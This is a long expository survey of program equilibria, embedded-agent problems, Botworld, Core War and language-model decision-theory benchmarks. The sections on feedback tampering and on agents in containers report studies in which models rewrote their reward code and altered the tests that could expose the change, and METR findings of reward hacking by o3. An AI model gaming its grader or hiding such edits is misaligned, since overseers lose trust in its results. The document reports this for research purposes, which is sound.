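Even specialists make mistakes about these programs. Critch and colleagues set it as an easy exercise to show that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that for large *k* it defects against every program. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent defects", and in logic that conditional is true whenever "I cooperate" is false. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore also prove the conditional, so by Löb's theorem DIMCID defects. The opponent's code plays no part in this result, even though DIMCID's rule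 seems to be about how the opponent would respond to cooperation. The program fails because it treats a statement about an action it won't take as information about that action's consequences.

Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, which Critch and colleagues had left open. The two programs are the same except that "cooperate" and "defect" are exchanged, but the proof system might treat the two words differently. Duclaux and colleagues built a system in which exchanging the words turns any proof into another of the same length. In this system, the two programs must make opposite moves. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates. The proof checker Lean has verified this result.

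For some other pairs of programs, nobody knows the outcome. One program may defect or cooperate only because its proof search failed, and an opponent with the same limit *k* may need to prove that failure. Whether such a proof can fit within *k* symbols is an open problem in logic. Duclaux and colleagues showed that a bounded PrudentBot exists, but whether it cooperates with its own copy depends on the answer to this problem. If the short proofs don't exist, the two copies defect against each other.

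### Programs that run their opponents

It can be very hard to prove anything about a program such as a large neural network. Running it is usually much easier. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the endless loop by having a program sometimes cooperate without looking at its opponent:

```
def GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    if random() < e: return "cooperate"
    return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
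```

When two of these programs meet, each call returns "cooperate" with probability *e*, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its result. The chain reaches its *n*th call with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ⁻¹, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the chain stops with probability 1. It takes 1/*e* calls on average, or 20 calls when *e* = 0.05. The last call returns "cooperate" and every earlier call copies it, so both programs cooperate.

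Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here the players meet only once, and the nested calls take the place of earlier rounds.

Against DefectBot, the program cooperates with probability *e*, so it is slightly exploitable. More generally, if an opponent cooperates with it with probability *q*, it cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*q*, and the opponent earns

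5(1 − *q*) + 10(*e* + (1 − *e*)*q*) = 5 + 10*e* + (5 − 10*e*)*q*.

If *e* is below 0.5, this is highest at *q* = 1, so full cooperation is the best response and two copies of the program form an equilibrium. A smaller *e* reduces what a defector can gain but lengthens the chain of calls. DefectBot earns 5.5 with *e* = 0.05 and 5.01 with *e* = 0.001, but at 0.001 two copies need 1,000 calls on average.

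GroundedFairBot also cooperates with a bounded FairBot whose limit is large enough. If FairBot can prove that GroundedFairBot will cooperate, FairBot cooperates. GroundedFairBot then cooperates too, either outright or by copying FairBot. So GroundedFairBot cooperates if its cooperation is provable, and Löb's theorem applies again.

With three players, the method can fail. A program that runs both of its opponents makes 2(1 − *e*) further calls on average. If *e* is below 0.5, that is more than one, so the calls may multiply forever. Running only one opponent, chosen at random, doesn't always help. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8. Player 1 can move 3 points from either of them to the other. If everyone cooperates, they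 all get 6. If player 2 defects, the others can limit its payoff to 5, but only if player 3 defects in response and player 1 takes 3 from player 2. Player 1 therefore has to know who defected first, but if it runs only player 2 and sees it defect, it can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

The solution gives all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below *e* and treats this count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. If the count is zero, the program moves at once. Otherwise, it runs all the programs on shortened copies of the list, which place them in earlier rounds. The depth of the calls can't exceed the count, so the programs halt, and each has access to the whole imaginary history.

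With a shared list of random numbers, such programs can reach any combination of average payoffs that the players could produce together, provided that each player gets more than the others could force it down to. If each program has only private random numbers, they can still fully cooperate in the three-player example. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that in some other games, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach every outcome that programs comparing source code can.

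### How the rules affect the winner

A program that runs its opponent may take too long, so the game needs a rule for that case. In theoretical work, a program that never halts can count as making a default move, such as defecting, as in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022).

In a 2013 tournament, 21 entrants submitted programs that played one round of the prisoner's dilemma against each of the others. Each program received its opponent's source code, had ten seconds to answer, and was not allowed to open files. A program that ran out of time scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if it had played a defector. The organiser chose this rule so that nobody would gain from a program that failed to finish.

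One entrant submitted a program that used the time limit against its opponents. It cooperated with obvious cooperators and otherwise waited nine seconds before defecting. An opponent that ran it twice would exceed the limit and score 0 instead of the 1 point for mutual defection. The delay didn't directly raise the entrant's own score, but it lowered rivals' scores, which helps in a contest with one winner.

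The top three programs ignored their opponents' source code and chose their moves at random, with the winner usually defecting. Reading or running such a program reveals how likely each move is, but not which move it will make next, unless the simulation uses the same random numbers as the real match.

Luck also strongly affected the results. Three programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. When someone reran the tournament 100 times, all three averaged about 26.1, the original winner fell to third place, and the program that waited nine seconds came first.

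In 2014, tetronian2 (a pseudonym) organised a follow-up tournament that let programs run each other but not read each other's source, and reduced the penalty for running out of time. GroundedFairBot can work under these rules, but CliqueBot and FairBot can't, because they need to compare or analyse their opponent's source.

Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that can only partly identify their opponents. Each program receives a signal that gives probabilities for which of eight programs it is facing. It cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a large enough total probability. They then simulated populations in which programs with above-average scores became more common. When programs required a total of 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, but every simulated population reached full cooperation if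 it removed 48%. These results assume that the short proofs in the open problem above don't exist.

Seeing more of an opponent helps only if it reveals what the opponent will do. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if players can always change their program's move without changing what the opponent observes, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game. In their example, an opponent sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs, so the program can defect on any other input without detection.

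### Language models that write the programs

In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models replace the human programmers. The study first tests whether models can understand strategic code, using SPARC, a benchmark of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public Python library. The model reads a strategy's code and predicts whether the strategy will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Running the code gives the correct answer.

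A model might recognise a famous strategy by its name, so SPARC has two further versions. The *masked* version removes comments and gives uninformative names to the classes (the units that define each strategy). The *obfuscated* version replaces every name in the code with an arbitrary string. The table shows the accuracy of eight of the twelve models. All columns of figures except the first show results for models that reasoned step by step.

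| Model | Original, no reasoning | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | – | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 80.1% | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7% | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.4% | 80.1% | 78.4% | 72.2% |
| Mistral Small | 40.2% | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
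| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 56.4% | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

Masking made almost no difference, and obfuscation lowered the strongest models' scores by only a few points, so they can't have relied mainly on names. Reasoning step by step helped every model that the researchers tested with and without it. Strategies that use random numbers were harder to predict. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher. The task is easier than FairBot's, because the opponent is always the same simple program and doesn't analyse the strategy in turn.

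In the games, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told each Kimi K2 agent to maximise its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, or to use deception wherever that helped. In each of ten *meta-rounds*, both agents wrote a strategy in English and then a Python program to carry it out, and the programs played ten rounds against each other. The programs could read each other's current code as they played. When writing a new program, each agent could see the opponent's previous program and the results so far, but not its strategy in English. The researchers ran each pairing ten times.

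The experiments used two games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 points per round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got 0. In the Coin Game, two players moved around a grid collecting coins. A player gained 1 point for taking a coin of its own colour and lost 2 when the opponent took one of that colour.

All three types generally earned the most when paired with the cooperative agent. The deceptive and payoff-maximising agents exploited it to some extent, but the deceptive agent did not do much better than its opponents overall. GPT-4o classified the programs' tactics and found the most attempts at exploitation among the deceptive agents, which were also the only ones to use feints often. The cooperative agents mostly used defensive countermeasures and sometimes copied their opponents' logic.

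The researchers traced how far the opponent's code influenced each program's decisions, and found that this influence peaked in the first meta-round and then fell sharply. The agents still adapted to each other, but mostly between games, when the models wrote new programs. In later meta-rounds, the judge classed only 9.9% of programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. Programs became simpler in the prisoner's dilemma, as agents settled on variants of tit for tat, but more complex in the Coin Game. One deceptive agent's program in the Coin Game tried each possible move, predicted a greedy opponent's reply and chose the move with the best result.

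Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to calculate how a mixed population of the three types would evolve. If *x* is a type's share of the population, *f* its average payoff and *m* the average payoff of the whole population, the share changes at the rate *x*(*f* − *m*). In the Coin Game, the payoff-maximising type always took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, depending on its initial mix of types.

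The study describes these end points as approximate program equilibria, but its result is weaker than those for CliqueBot and FairBot. It shows that none of the three instructions would do better in such a population, whereas a program equilibrium requires that no program of any kind would do better.

The design also lets an opponent read only the submitted program, not the model that wrote it and will write the next one. In the first meta-round, two models that submit the same program get the same expected score against the same opponent, however each model arrived at the program. Over ten meta-rounds, the models play an ordinary repeated game in which each move is a program.

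These games therefore don't test whether a model can predict its own choices. To write a good program, a model has to predict what the program will do, but that takes the same skill as predicting anyone else's code. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer mention that players could instead submit prompts for a language model to interpret. The model's answer would then be the move, and an opponent that had read the prompt would still have to predict or run the model. If both players used the same model, it would have to predict itself.

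## Environments that contain the agent

In an open-source game, programs can read each other but not change each other. They lose this protection if they are part of the world they act in. Another program may then overwrite an agent's memory, a careless action may damage its sensors, and even the process of reaching a decision may affect that world.

Demski and Garrabrant compare Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside her world, and trace four problems to the four differences between them.

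| Feature of an embedded agent | What becomes difficult | Name of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| It has no clean input and output channels | Working out what each action would lead to, when the action is itself a fact about the world | Decision theory |
| It is smaller than its world | Learning about a world too large for any of its hypotheses to describe in full | Embedded world-models |
| It can reason about itself and alter itself | Creating a more capable successor that still pursues the original goals | Robust delegation |
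| It consists of the same kind of parts as everything else | Keeping its own parts from working towards goals of their own | Subsystem alignment |

The problems overlap. For example, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear where the agent's output ends. Obstacles other than size can also prevent an accurate model. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the route of an unfinished road whose builders will read the map and then build something else, so that no map of the road can be right, however large it is.

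### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant show how an agent that reasons about its own code can choose the $5 bill. In their example, the agent and the world are programs that can each refer to the other's source code.

```
def world():
    if agent() == 10: return 10
    if agent() == 5: return 5

def agent():
    search for a proof of a sentence of the form
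        "if agent() == 5 then world() == x, and
         if agent() == 10 then world() == y"
        where x is greater than y
    if the search finds one: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

The numbers *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the agent searches for proofs for long enough, it always takes the 5, even though it is designed to take the 10 unless it can prove that the 5 is better. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0".

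1. Suppose P is provable. The agent finds the proof, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the 5.
2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half also counts as true, because its "if" part is false: the agent does not take the 10.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can check this reasoning, because it has the code of both programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

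Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. Every step in it is correct, but "if it takes the 10, it gets 0" is true only because the agent never takes the 10. The bounded program DIMCID, which defects against everyone, fails for the same reason.

The problem can arise even without the default, under which the agent can take the 5 only by finding a proof. Suppose the agent instead looks for any proof about what both actions yield, tries short proofs first, and takes whichever action comes out better. In this simple world, it takes the 10, because the genuine proof is very short. But a programmer could replace `world` with a program that does the same thing and is harder to analyse. This makes the genuine proof longer but hardly lengthens the spurious one, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

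The difficulty remains when an agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. An agent that is certain to take the 5 gives taking the 10 a probability of zero, so its expected payoff given that it takes the 10 is 0/0. A little uncertainty makes this expected payoff well defined but not necessarily sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster because it would be malfunctioning, so it keeps going left.

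The agent could also force itself to try each action now and then. This works if it can't predict when it will experiment, but an occasional experiment may not have the same results as a habit. In another of their examples, an applicant for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may overlook a tiny random chance of theft but would never hire a regular thief, so the applicant would wrongly learn from its experiments that stealing pays.

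Demski and Garrabrant use the case to show that nobody has a satisfactory account of "what would happen if I did otherwise" for an agent that knows what it will do. They do not predict that future machines will struggle to choose between two banknotes. In an ordinary environment with rewards of 5 and 10, an agent that made the mistake would score 5, so the mistake would show in its score. But the environment would not cause the mistake in an agent that did not have its own code and the world's code. Language models do not usually choose by searching for formal proofs, so they may never make the mistake in this form.

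### Botworld

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) built Botworld in 2014 to make such problems concrete. MIRI's *New Report* describes it as a toy environment for studying agents that modify themselves. Each cell in its grid is either a wall or a square that can hold any number of robots and items. Every robot contains a small computer with numbered memory slots, called *registers*, which hold its program, input, next command and anything else it stores.

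In Soares's *Illiterate Botworld* (2014), a version of the Botworld source code, a robot can move, do nothing, lift or drop items, or inspect, destroy or build robots. Inspecting a robot reveals everything in its registers. Robot parts are items too, so one robot can take another apart and rebuild it with a different program.

Botworld's scoring has to work even if the player's robot has been destroyed or has built others. Each player writes the initial program for one robot and owns a home square. At the end, the player's score is the value of everything the robots in that square are carrying, no matter which robots they are.

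Soares's *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* presents a game called Precommitment. It has two cells and lasts five steps. The player's robot, Rob, starts in the left cell, its home square, with cargo worth 1. Another robot, Omega, starts in the right cell with cargo worth 100, and has shields that Rob cannot break in time. Omega will trade its cargo for Rob's, but only if Rob has visibly committed itself to the trade. To win, Rob has to do the following:

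1. Move into the right cell, where Omega can inspect it.
2. Arrange its first eight registers so that they will plainly make it drop its cargo on the next step, and wait while Omega checks them.
3. Drop its cargo as Omega drops its own.
4. Lift Omega's cargo.
5. Return to the left cell, where the cargo counts as 100 points.

Rob's program might be enormous, so instead of simulating Rob, Omega checks that one register is empty, that another holds the command to drop the cargo, and that the rest contain short programs that wait, issue the command and wait again. After that, Rob may run any program. Omega will turn down some robots that would have kept the bargain, but it won't accept any that would break it.

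Soares uses the game as an argument against AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI cannot be computed, but a version called AIXItl limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. If AIXItl ran on Rob's computer, it would choose only what goes into the command register. It could not rearrange the registers that hold its own program, so it would never pass Omega's check, even after unlimited practice. A short program with the right moves written in gets the full 100.

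Precommitment rewards Rob for how it produces its actions as well as the actions themselves. Two robots might choose the same command in every situation and still get different scores, because one has its registers in the required order and the other does not. Even an environment that ran copies of both robots could not distinguish them if it compared only their choices.

Readers of Soares's essay disputed what the game proves about AIXItl. One pointed out that the short program wins because its author knew the rules. An agent that could rewrite itself but didn't know the rules would probably replace itself with something useless before it learned them. Another proposed a way for AIXItl to play after all. Rob's computer would treat each AIXItl output as a new program, back up AIXItl, run the new program until it finished, and then restore the backup.

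This scheme might well work, since Omega checks only eight registers and the backup could go in another. Soares's result would then depend on how the programmer connects AIXItl to the robot, much as a language model's score depends on its harness. But the reader who proposed the scheme acknowledged that AIXItl would still not understand that it could die or lose its backup. Soares replied that such repairs take a lot of work, and that a model designed for self-modification would be a better place to start.

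A second game in the essay, HeatingUp, does not require anyone to read code. Rob can cooperate or exploit Omega, and Omega can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If Rob exploits a cooperating Omega, Rob gets 3 and Omega gets 0. If Omega defects, both get 1. Rob can work out how to exploit Omega only through a long calculation, which warms its circuits, and Omega defects whenever Rob is warm. Rob should therefore cooperate without thinking hard. AIXItl runs a vast number of programs before every move, so it is always warm and gets 1. One reader suggested that Rob could instead run hot all the time and usually cooperate, so that Omega could learn nothing from its temperature. That could help against an Omega that adapts, but not against one that is committed to its rule.

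### Core War

In Botworld, a robot's program sits in its own registers, and other robots can reach it only through certain commands. Core War, a programming game from 1984, has no such boundary. Its world is a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. Players write programs called *warriors*, and a simulator places them at random positions in the memory and runs one instruction from each in turn. The last warrior still running wins.

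Because the memory does not distinguish code from data, a warrior can overwrite its opponents or itself. Some warriors scatter instructions that terminate any program executing them. Others fill the memory with copies of themselves, and still others search for an opponent before they attack.

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, had a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write warriors. On average, a single first attempt beat 1.7% of 294 warriors written by people, and a set of eight attempts contained a winner against 22.1% of them. The researchers then had the model revise its warriors in a separate run of 1,000 revisions against each human warrior. A program kept the best warrior for each style of play so that the search would not settle on one approach too early. Together, these warriors beat 89.1% of the human ones and beat or tied with 96.3%. But each was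 developed against a single opponent, and on average one such warrior could beat or tie with only 27.9% of the human warriors.

In a second experiment, each new warrior had to fight the winners of earlier rounds. Over 96 separate runs, the warriors became steadily better against human-written opponents they had not met during the search, and one beat 80% of them. Warriors from different runs also came to perform more alike, although their code stayed just as varied. When each warrior had to beat only the previous winner, the runs produced many rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Using up to ten earlier winners as opponents reduced these cycles by 77%.

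These results provide little evidence about whether a language model can cope with being embedded. The model wrote its warriors from outside the memory, where nothing could overwrite it, and had a manual for the language. The warriors are embedded, but they do not need to model their world in any detail. Fast, simple attacks work well when one short loop can alter much of the memory, and a warrior that stopped to analyse its opponent might be destroyed before it finished. Miles (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, adds that Core War has only one goal, which leaves its programs little to learn. Miles also considers the warriors only nearly embedded, since the simulator keeps track of which instruction each will run next and no warrior can alter that record.

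### Decision processes that can change the agent

Miles wanted a model that could hold embedded agents but still run standard learning algorithms. In it, an agent consists of a set of sensors, a set of actions and a "brain", which is its learning rule together with whatever it has learned. The simulation repeats this loop:

```
for each agent:
    perception = what agent.sensors report about state, agents and rewards
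    action, agent.brain = agent.brain(reward, perception, agent.actions)
rewards = reward_function(state, actions)
state, agents = transition(state, agents, actions)
```

In Gym, `step` returns an observation and a reward. In the last line here, `transition` also returns the agents, so the world can remove a camera, add an arm, erase a memory or delete an agent. Sensors also receive the list of agents, so one agent can perceive another's brain.

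One of Miles's tests adapts a problem by Leike and colleagues. An agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and one square holds whisky. Stepping on it raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so nine moves in ten become random. In Miles's version, the effect never wears off. Q-learning has no way to avoid the whisky and does badly.

Miles's own algorithm, *just-copy-it*, uses Q-learning until it detects a square that would modify it. It then creates a restricted copy of itself, sends the copy to the square, and tracks the copy's rewards for a fixed period. If the copy does better than the original did, the original accepts the modification too.

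The copying algorithm usually avoided the whisky. In one run, the copy happened to do well after drinking it, so the original drank it too. Miles then added two more squares, coffee and soap. Coffee sets the exploration rate back to 0.05, and Q-learning learned to drink it, because whisky does not damage what the agent has learned. Soap erases everything the agent has learned. Q-learning could not learn to avoid it, but the copying algorithm could, because only the copy lost its memory.

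A second test takes place in a simulated file system. The agent earns rewards for sorting files and can run three programs. One gives it a faster sorting method, one removes its ability to sort, and one clears its memory. The copying algorithm accepted the first and avoided the other two. Q-learning with permission to run programs lost its ability to sort and earned nothing, while Q-learning without permission did reasonably well with the slower method.

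The comparison favours Miles's algorithm, which has sensors that show which actions would modify it and a command for making copies. Miles argues that these would not help Q-learning, which would make and delete copies at random. The method is also limited because a modification that helps for a million steps and then destroys the agent would pass any shorter trial.

Miles also uses the model for Parfit's hitchhiker, a relative of Newcomb's problem. A driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert and can judge with 98% accuracy whether she will pay him once they reach the city. He takes her only if he expects her to pay. Being rescued is worth 1,000,000 to her, and paying costs 20. On average, she gets 0.98 × 999,980, or about 980,000, if she is disposed to pay, and 0.02 × 1,000,000, or 20,000, if she is not.

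In Miles's version, the driver has a sensor that reads her brain and reports whether she will pay. This states the problem neatly, but the sensor does the same job as `predict(agent)`, and Miles doesn't specify how it works. The definition allows two agents whose sensors each report what the other's sensor reports, so neither has a defined value. Miles suggests limiting the computation available to brains and sensors. Other parts of the model also remain outside the world. Rewards arrive through a channel that no agent can reach, and a sensor can vanish but can't be damaged.

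### What a test world would need

Miles sets out requirements for a more fully embedded test in the essay *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents*. The world should be able to represent the standard dilemmas, including the five-and-ten problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma, Death in Damascus and a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. An agent should have to discover which dilemma it faces, because it is easy to write a program that passes a single known test. A tester should be able to put one agent in another's place and compare their scores, so the world contains money for agents to collect. The world should also allow reliable predictors and run fast enough for a computer to search through many candidate agents.

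The proposed design resembles Core War. Its memory is circular, and some cells contain money. Instructions refer to other cells by their distance, so a program has no information about its absolute position. For the twin prisoner's dilemma, a program called Omega copies the same agent to two places. For Newcomb's problem, Omega finds the agent in memory, copies it, isolates the copy, runs it, and opens one of two boxes according to what the copy does. The sketch does not yet specify several steps, including how Omega starts the real agent afterwards.

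**Can a predictor fit inside the world?** No program can perfectly simulate a part of the world that includes itself, because the simulation would need more room than the program has. Miles replies that a predictor only has to be fairly good. It could also have ten turns for each of the agent's, or memory that the agent can read but not change. Results from Core War offer some support. Kumar and colleagues found that a simple statistical model, given only a numerical summary of a warrior's code, accounted for 46% of the variation in how many human-written warriors the warrior beat or tied with. The model is far from a reliable predictor, but it required no simulated battles.

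Safety may be a bigger problem than size. Omega has to run the agent's code without getting stuck in an endless loop or letting the copy escape or move the money. Miles has no solution but suggests that the predictor could be outside the world, where the agent could not find or interfere with it. The predictor would then work like the environments that run a copy of the agent.

The tester has to mark where the agent's code begins, which may give away the answer. Demski and Garrabrant argue that anyone who can imagine putting a different agent into a problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, "which is most of the work". An agent inside the world isn't given that boundary. Miles responds by pausing the agent at the start while other programs copy and use its code. When the agent resumes, it has to work out what has happened and which parts of the world now behave as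 it does.

This reply raises again the question of how far an agent's choice extends, but the scorer still has to identify whose money is whose. A reader of the essay objected that collecting money requires a fixed boundary around each agent. One suggestion in reply was to let agents paint the money in their own colour, so that the score would depend on the state of the world and not on who holds what. Botworld's home squares do something similar.

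The agent's designer may still be outside the environment, since the world can't damage the designer, who also knows things the agent does not. Miles answers that the designer cannot intervene once the simulation starts, so any knowledge has to be in the program. This answer works only if the tests are varied and unfamiliar. In Precommitment, for example, the short winning program contains the solution but no general ability to find it. Miles proposes a contest with some public and some private environments, which would make it harder to win by writing solutions into the program. Private tests would not guarantee that researchers understand the agents, however. Miles thinks the project would most likely fail by producing successful agents that nobody can interpret, although researchers could still run experiments on them.

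### Tampering with feedback

Storing money in a memory cell still leaves the reward secure, because only the tester counts the reward. *REALab* (2020), a DeepMind platform, does not assume the reward is secure. Its agents act in a simulated three-dimensional world, and their feedback passes through physical objects in that world. An agent can push these objects to change its feedback without doing the task. The tester separately records how well the agent really did, and comparing this record with the feedback shows whether the agent has tampered.

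A standard learner learns from the feedback it receives, so it has an incentive to tamper with that feedback. DeepMind researchers proposed a partial remedy called *decoupled approval*. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks for feedback on the other. If the action it carries out corrupts the feedback, the corruption does not systematically favour that action. This removes the incentive for certain kinds of corruption, but the agent may still receive wrong feedback.

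### Language-model agents on real machines

A language-model agent that works in a container is only partly embedded in its environment. The model usually runs on another computer, where the agent's commands cannot reach it. But the container holds the agent's notes, the files it works on and sometimes the tests that will grade it.

The specification of such a task may list only two or three actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, but a single command can do almost anything the machine permits. In GDL, the rules determine every legal move, and the game master rejects any other. On a real machine, the designer writes down what the agent should do, but the permissions, the installed software and the network determine what it can do, and nobody has a complete list of those possible actions.

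*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, measured how often a model used this freedom to change its own score. The researchers trained the model on a series of tasks that it could game, starting with flattery and ending with altering a checklist. They then gave it a new task in which it could access the code that calculated its reward. Although nobody had trained it to tamper with that code, it changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 700. In seven of those, it also altered the tests that might have exposed the change. A model that had not been trained on the earlier tasks never changed its reward in 100,000 attempts.

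Later models did it without any special training. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, the evaluation group METR (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring or the setup in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a set of more general software tasks. METR suggested that the difference arose because the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks. These counts include exploiting existing faults in a grader as well as changing it. The rates are for a 2025 model and may not hold for current ones, but the gap between them shows how much the rate can depend on what the designer lets the model access.

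A designer can keep the grader out of the container, but an agent with internet access can still affect people outside the test. For example, it could submit false information through a form on a public website, and someone might act on it. Building a fresh container resets the agent's files for the next attempt, but it cannot take back a message that has reached an outside server.

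## Described problems and running environments for language models

In most tests of how language models handle Newcomb's problem, the tester describes the boxes and the predictor in a paragraph and asks the model what it would do. These tests need no software container, because nothing actually predicts the model's choice or fills a box. The only result is the model's answer.

### A dataset of described problems

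Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published the best-known collection of such questions in 2024. It is now called DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark). According to the research group Epoch AI, it contains 537 multiple-choice questions, mostly original ones written by Oesterheld. A second specialist checked the answers.

Of these questions, 407 test *capability* and have a correct answer. For example, a question may ask what causal decision theory would recommend in a given scenario. Random guessing scores 40% on these. The other 130 questions ask about *attitudes*, such as whether the model would take one box or two. They have no agreed answer, so Epoch AI leaves them out of its accuracy score.

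A model might take both boxes because it accepts the causal argument or because it misread the problem. If it does well on the capability questions, a misreading is less likely.

Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with higher capability scores agreed more often with evidential decision theory, which usually favors taking one box in Newcomb-like problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, reports the same pattern among newer Claude models. Capability and agreement with evidential theory both rose when the models used more computation to answer.

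The capability questions have become too easy to rank the best models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 answers 98% of the questions correctly.

The attitude scores need careful interpretation because other theories can recommend the same choice as evidential theory. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, also recommends taking one box. Anthropic found 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what this theory or a closely related one would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that functional and evidential theory agreed, and it always followed their recommendation. In the other 12, it concluded that functional theory agreed with causal theory, and it followed functional theory in ten.

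One of those cases was XOR Blackmail. A perfect predictor sends an agent a letter demanding $100 million, but only if exactly one of two things is true: the agent faces a scandal that will cost $150 million, or the agent will pay after receiving the letter. Paying is therefore evidence that there is no scandal, so an agent following evidential decision theory pays. But paying does not prevent a scandal, and an agent that always refuses gets a letter only when there is one. Mythos 5 refused to pay.

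Some attitude questions also measure things other than decision theory. Emery Cooper, who checked the dataset, gives an example in which an AI assistant notices that a program will make an agent behave more as causal theory recommends, and must decide whether it has to warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. This counts as the causal answer, but an evidentialist could easily agree that no warning is necessary.

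### Four differences from a running environment

A model's answer to a described problem may differ from its behaviour in a running one for at least four reasons.

| In a described problem | An experiment to detect the difference |
|---|---|
| The model may doubt the predictor | State the predictor's accuracy to some models, and let others check its record |
| The model may know the puzzle from training | Change the story and the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong |
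| The model may say one thing and do another | Ask for its recommendation, then have it play for a score in a separate conversation |
| Nobody predicts anything | Let the model play many rounds, or train it on the results, with a real predictor and with a fake one |

### Belief in the predictor

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma after reading a score, varied between 0% and 100%, for how similar the other player supposedly was to them. They sampled each decision ten times. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

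Six of the models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. This roughly fits a simple calculation. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two defectors get 5 each. If one switches to cooperating and believes the other will switch too with probability *b*, its expected payoff is 10*b*, which is more than 5 when *b* exceeds 0.5. Kundu and colleagues derive the same threshold for their game.

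GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, even 100%. It tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it could not influence, so it may have believed the score and reasoned as a causalist. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven of ten samples at 80% but in none at 100%. Perhaps it found a perfect score hard to believe, but a tester can't tell from its choices alone. The tester could also ask the model how likely the other player is to cooperate if the model cooperates, and if the model defects.

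Other models trusted the score too much. The researchers told five models where the score came from, which in some cases was random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised that a random score was uninformative, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash responded to random scores much as they did to real ones.

A running environment could replace the stated score with evidence, such as a record of how often the two players made the same choice. Kundu and colleagues mention a study by Meulemans and colleagues in which agents infer their similarity from past interactions.

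### Familiar puzzles

*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, gave seven models Newcomb's problem, and all of them took one box. The author then asked whether they would change their answer if the prize were $1,001 instead of $1,000,000, with $1,000 still in the clear box.

With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxing would now earn $990.99 on average and two-boxing $1,010.01, so even an evidentialist should take both boxes. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two-boxing. Grok 4 calculated nearly the same averages but still took one box, so its answer did not depend on its calculation. It may have been repeating the familiar answer or following a principle.

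The test is less informative about the other four models because the prompt didn't state the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor is perfect, one-boxing still earns $1 more. A better test would state the accuracy and disguise the story.

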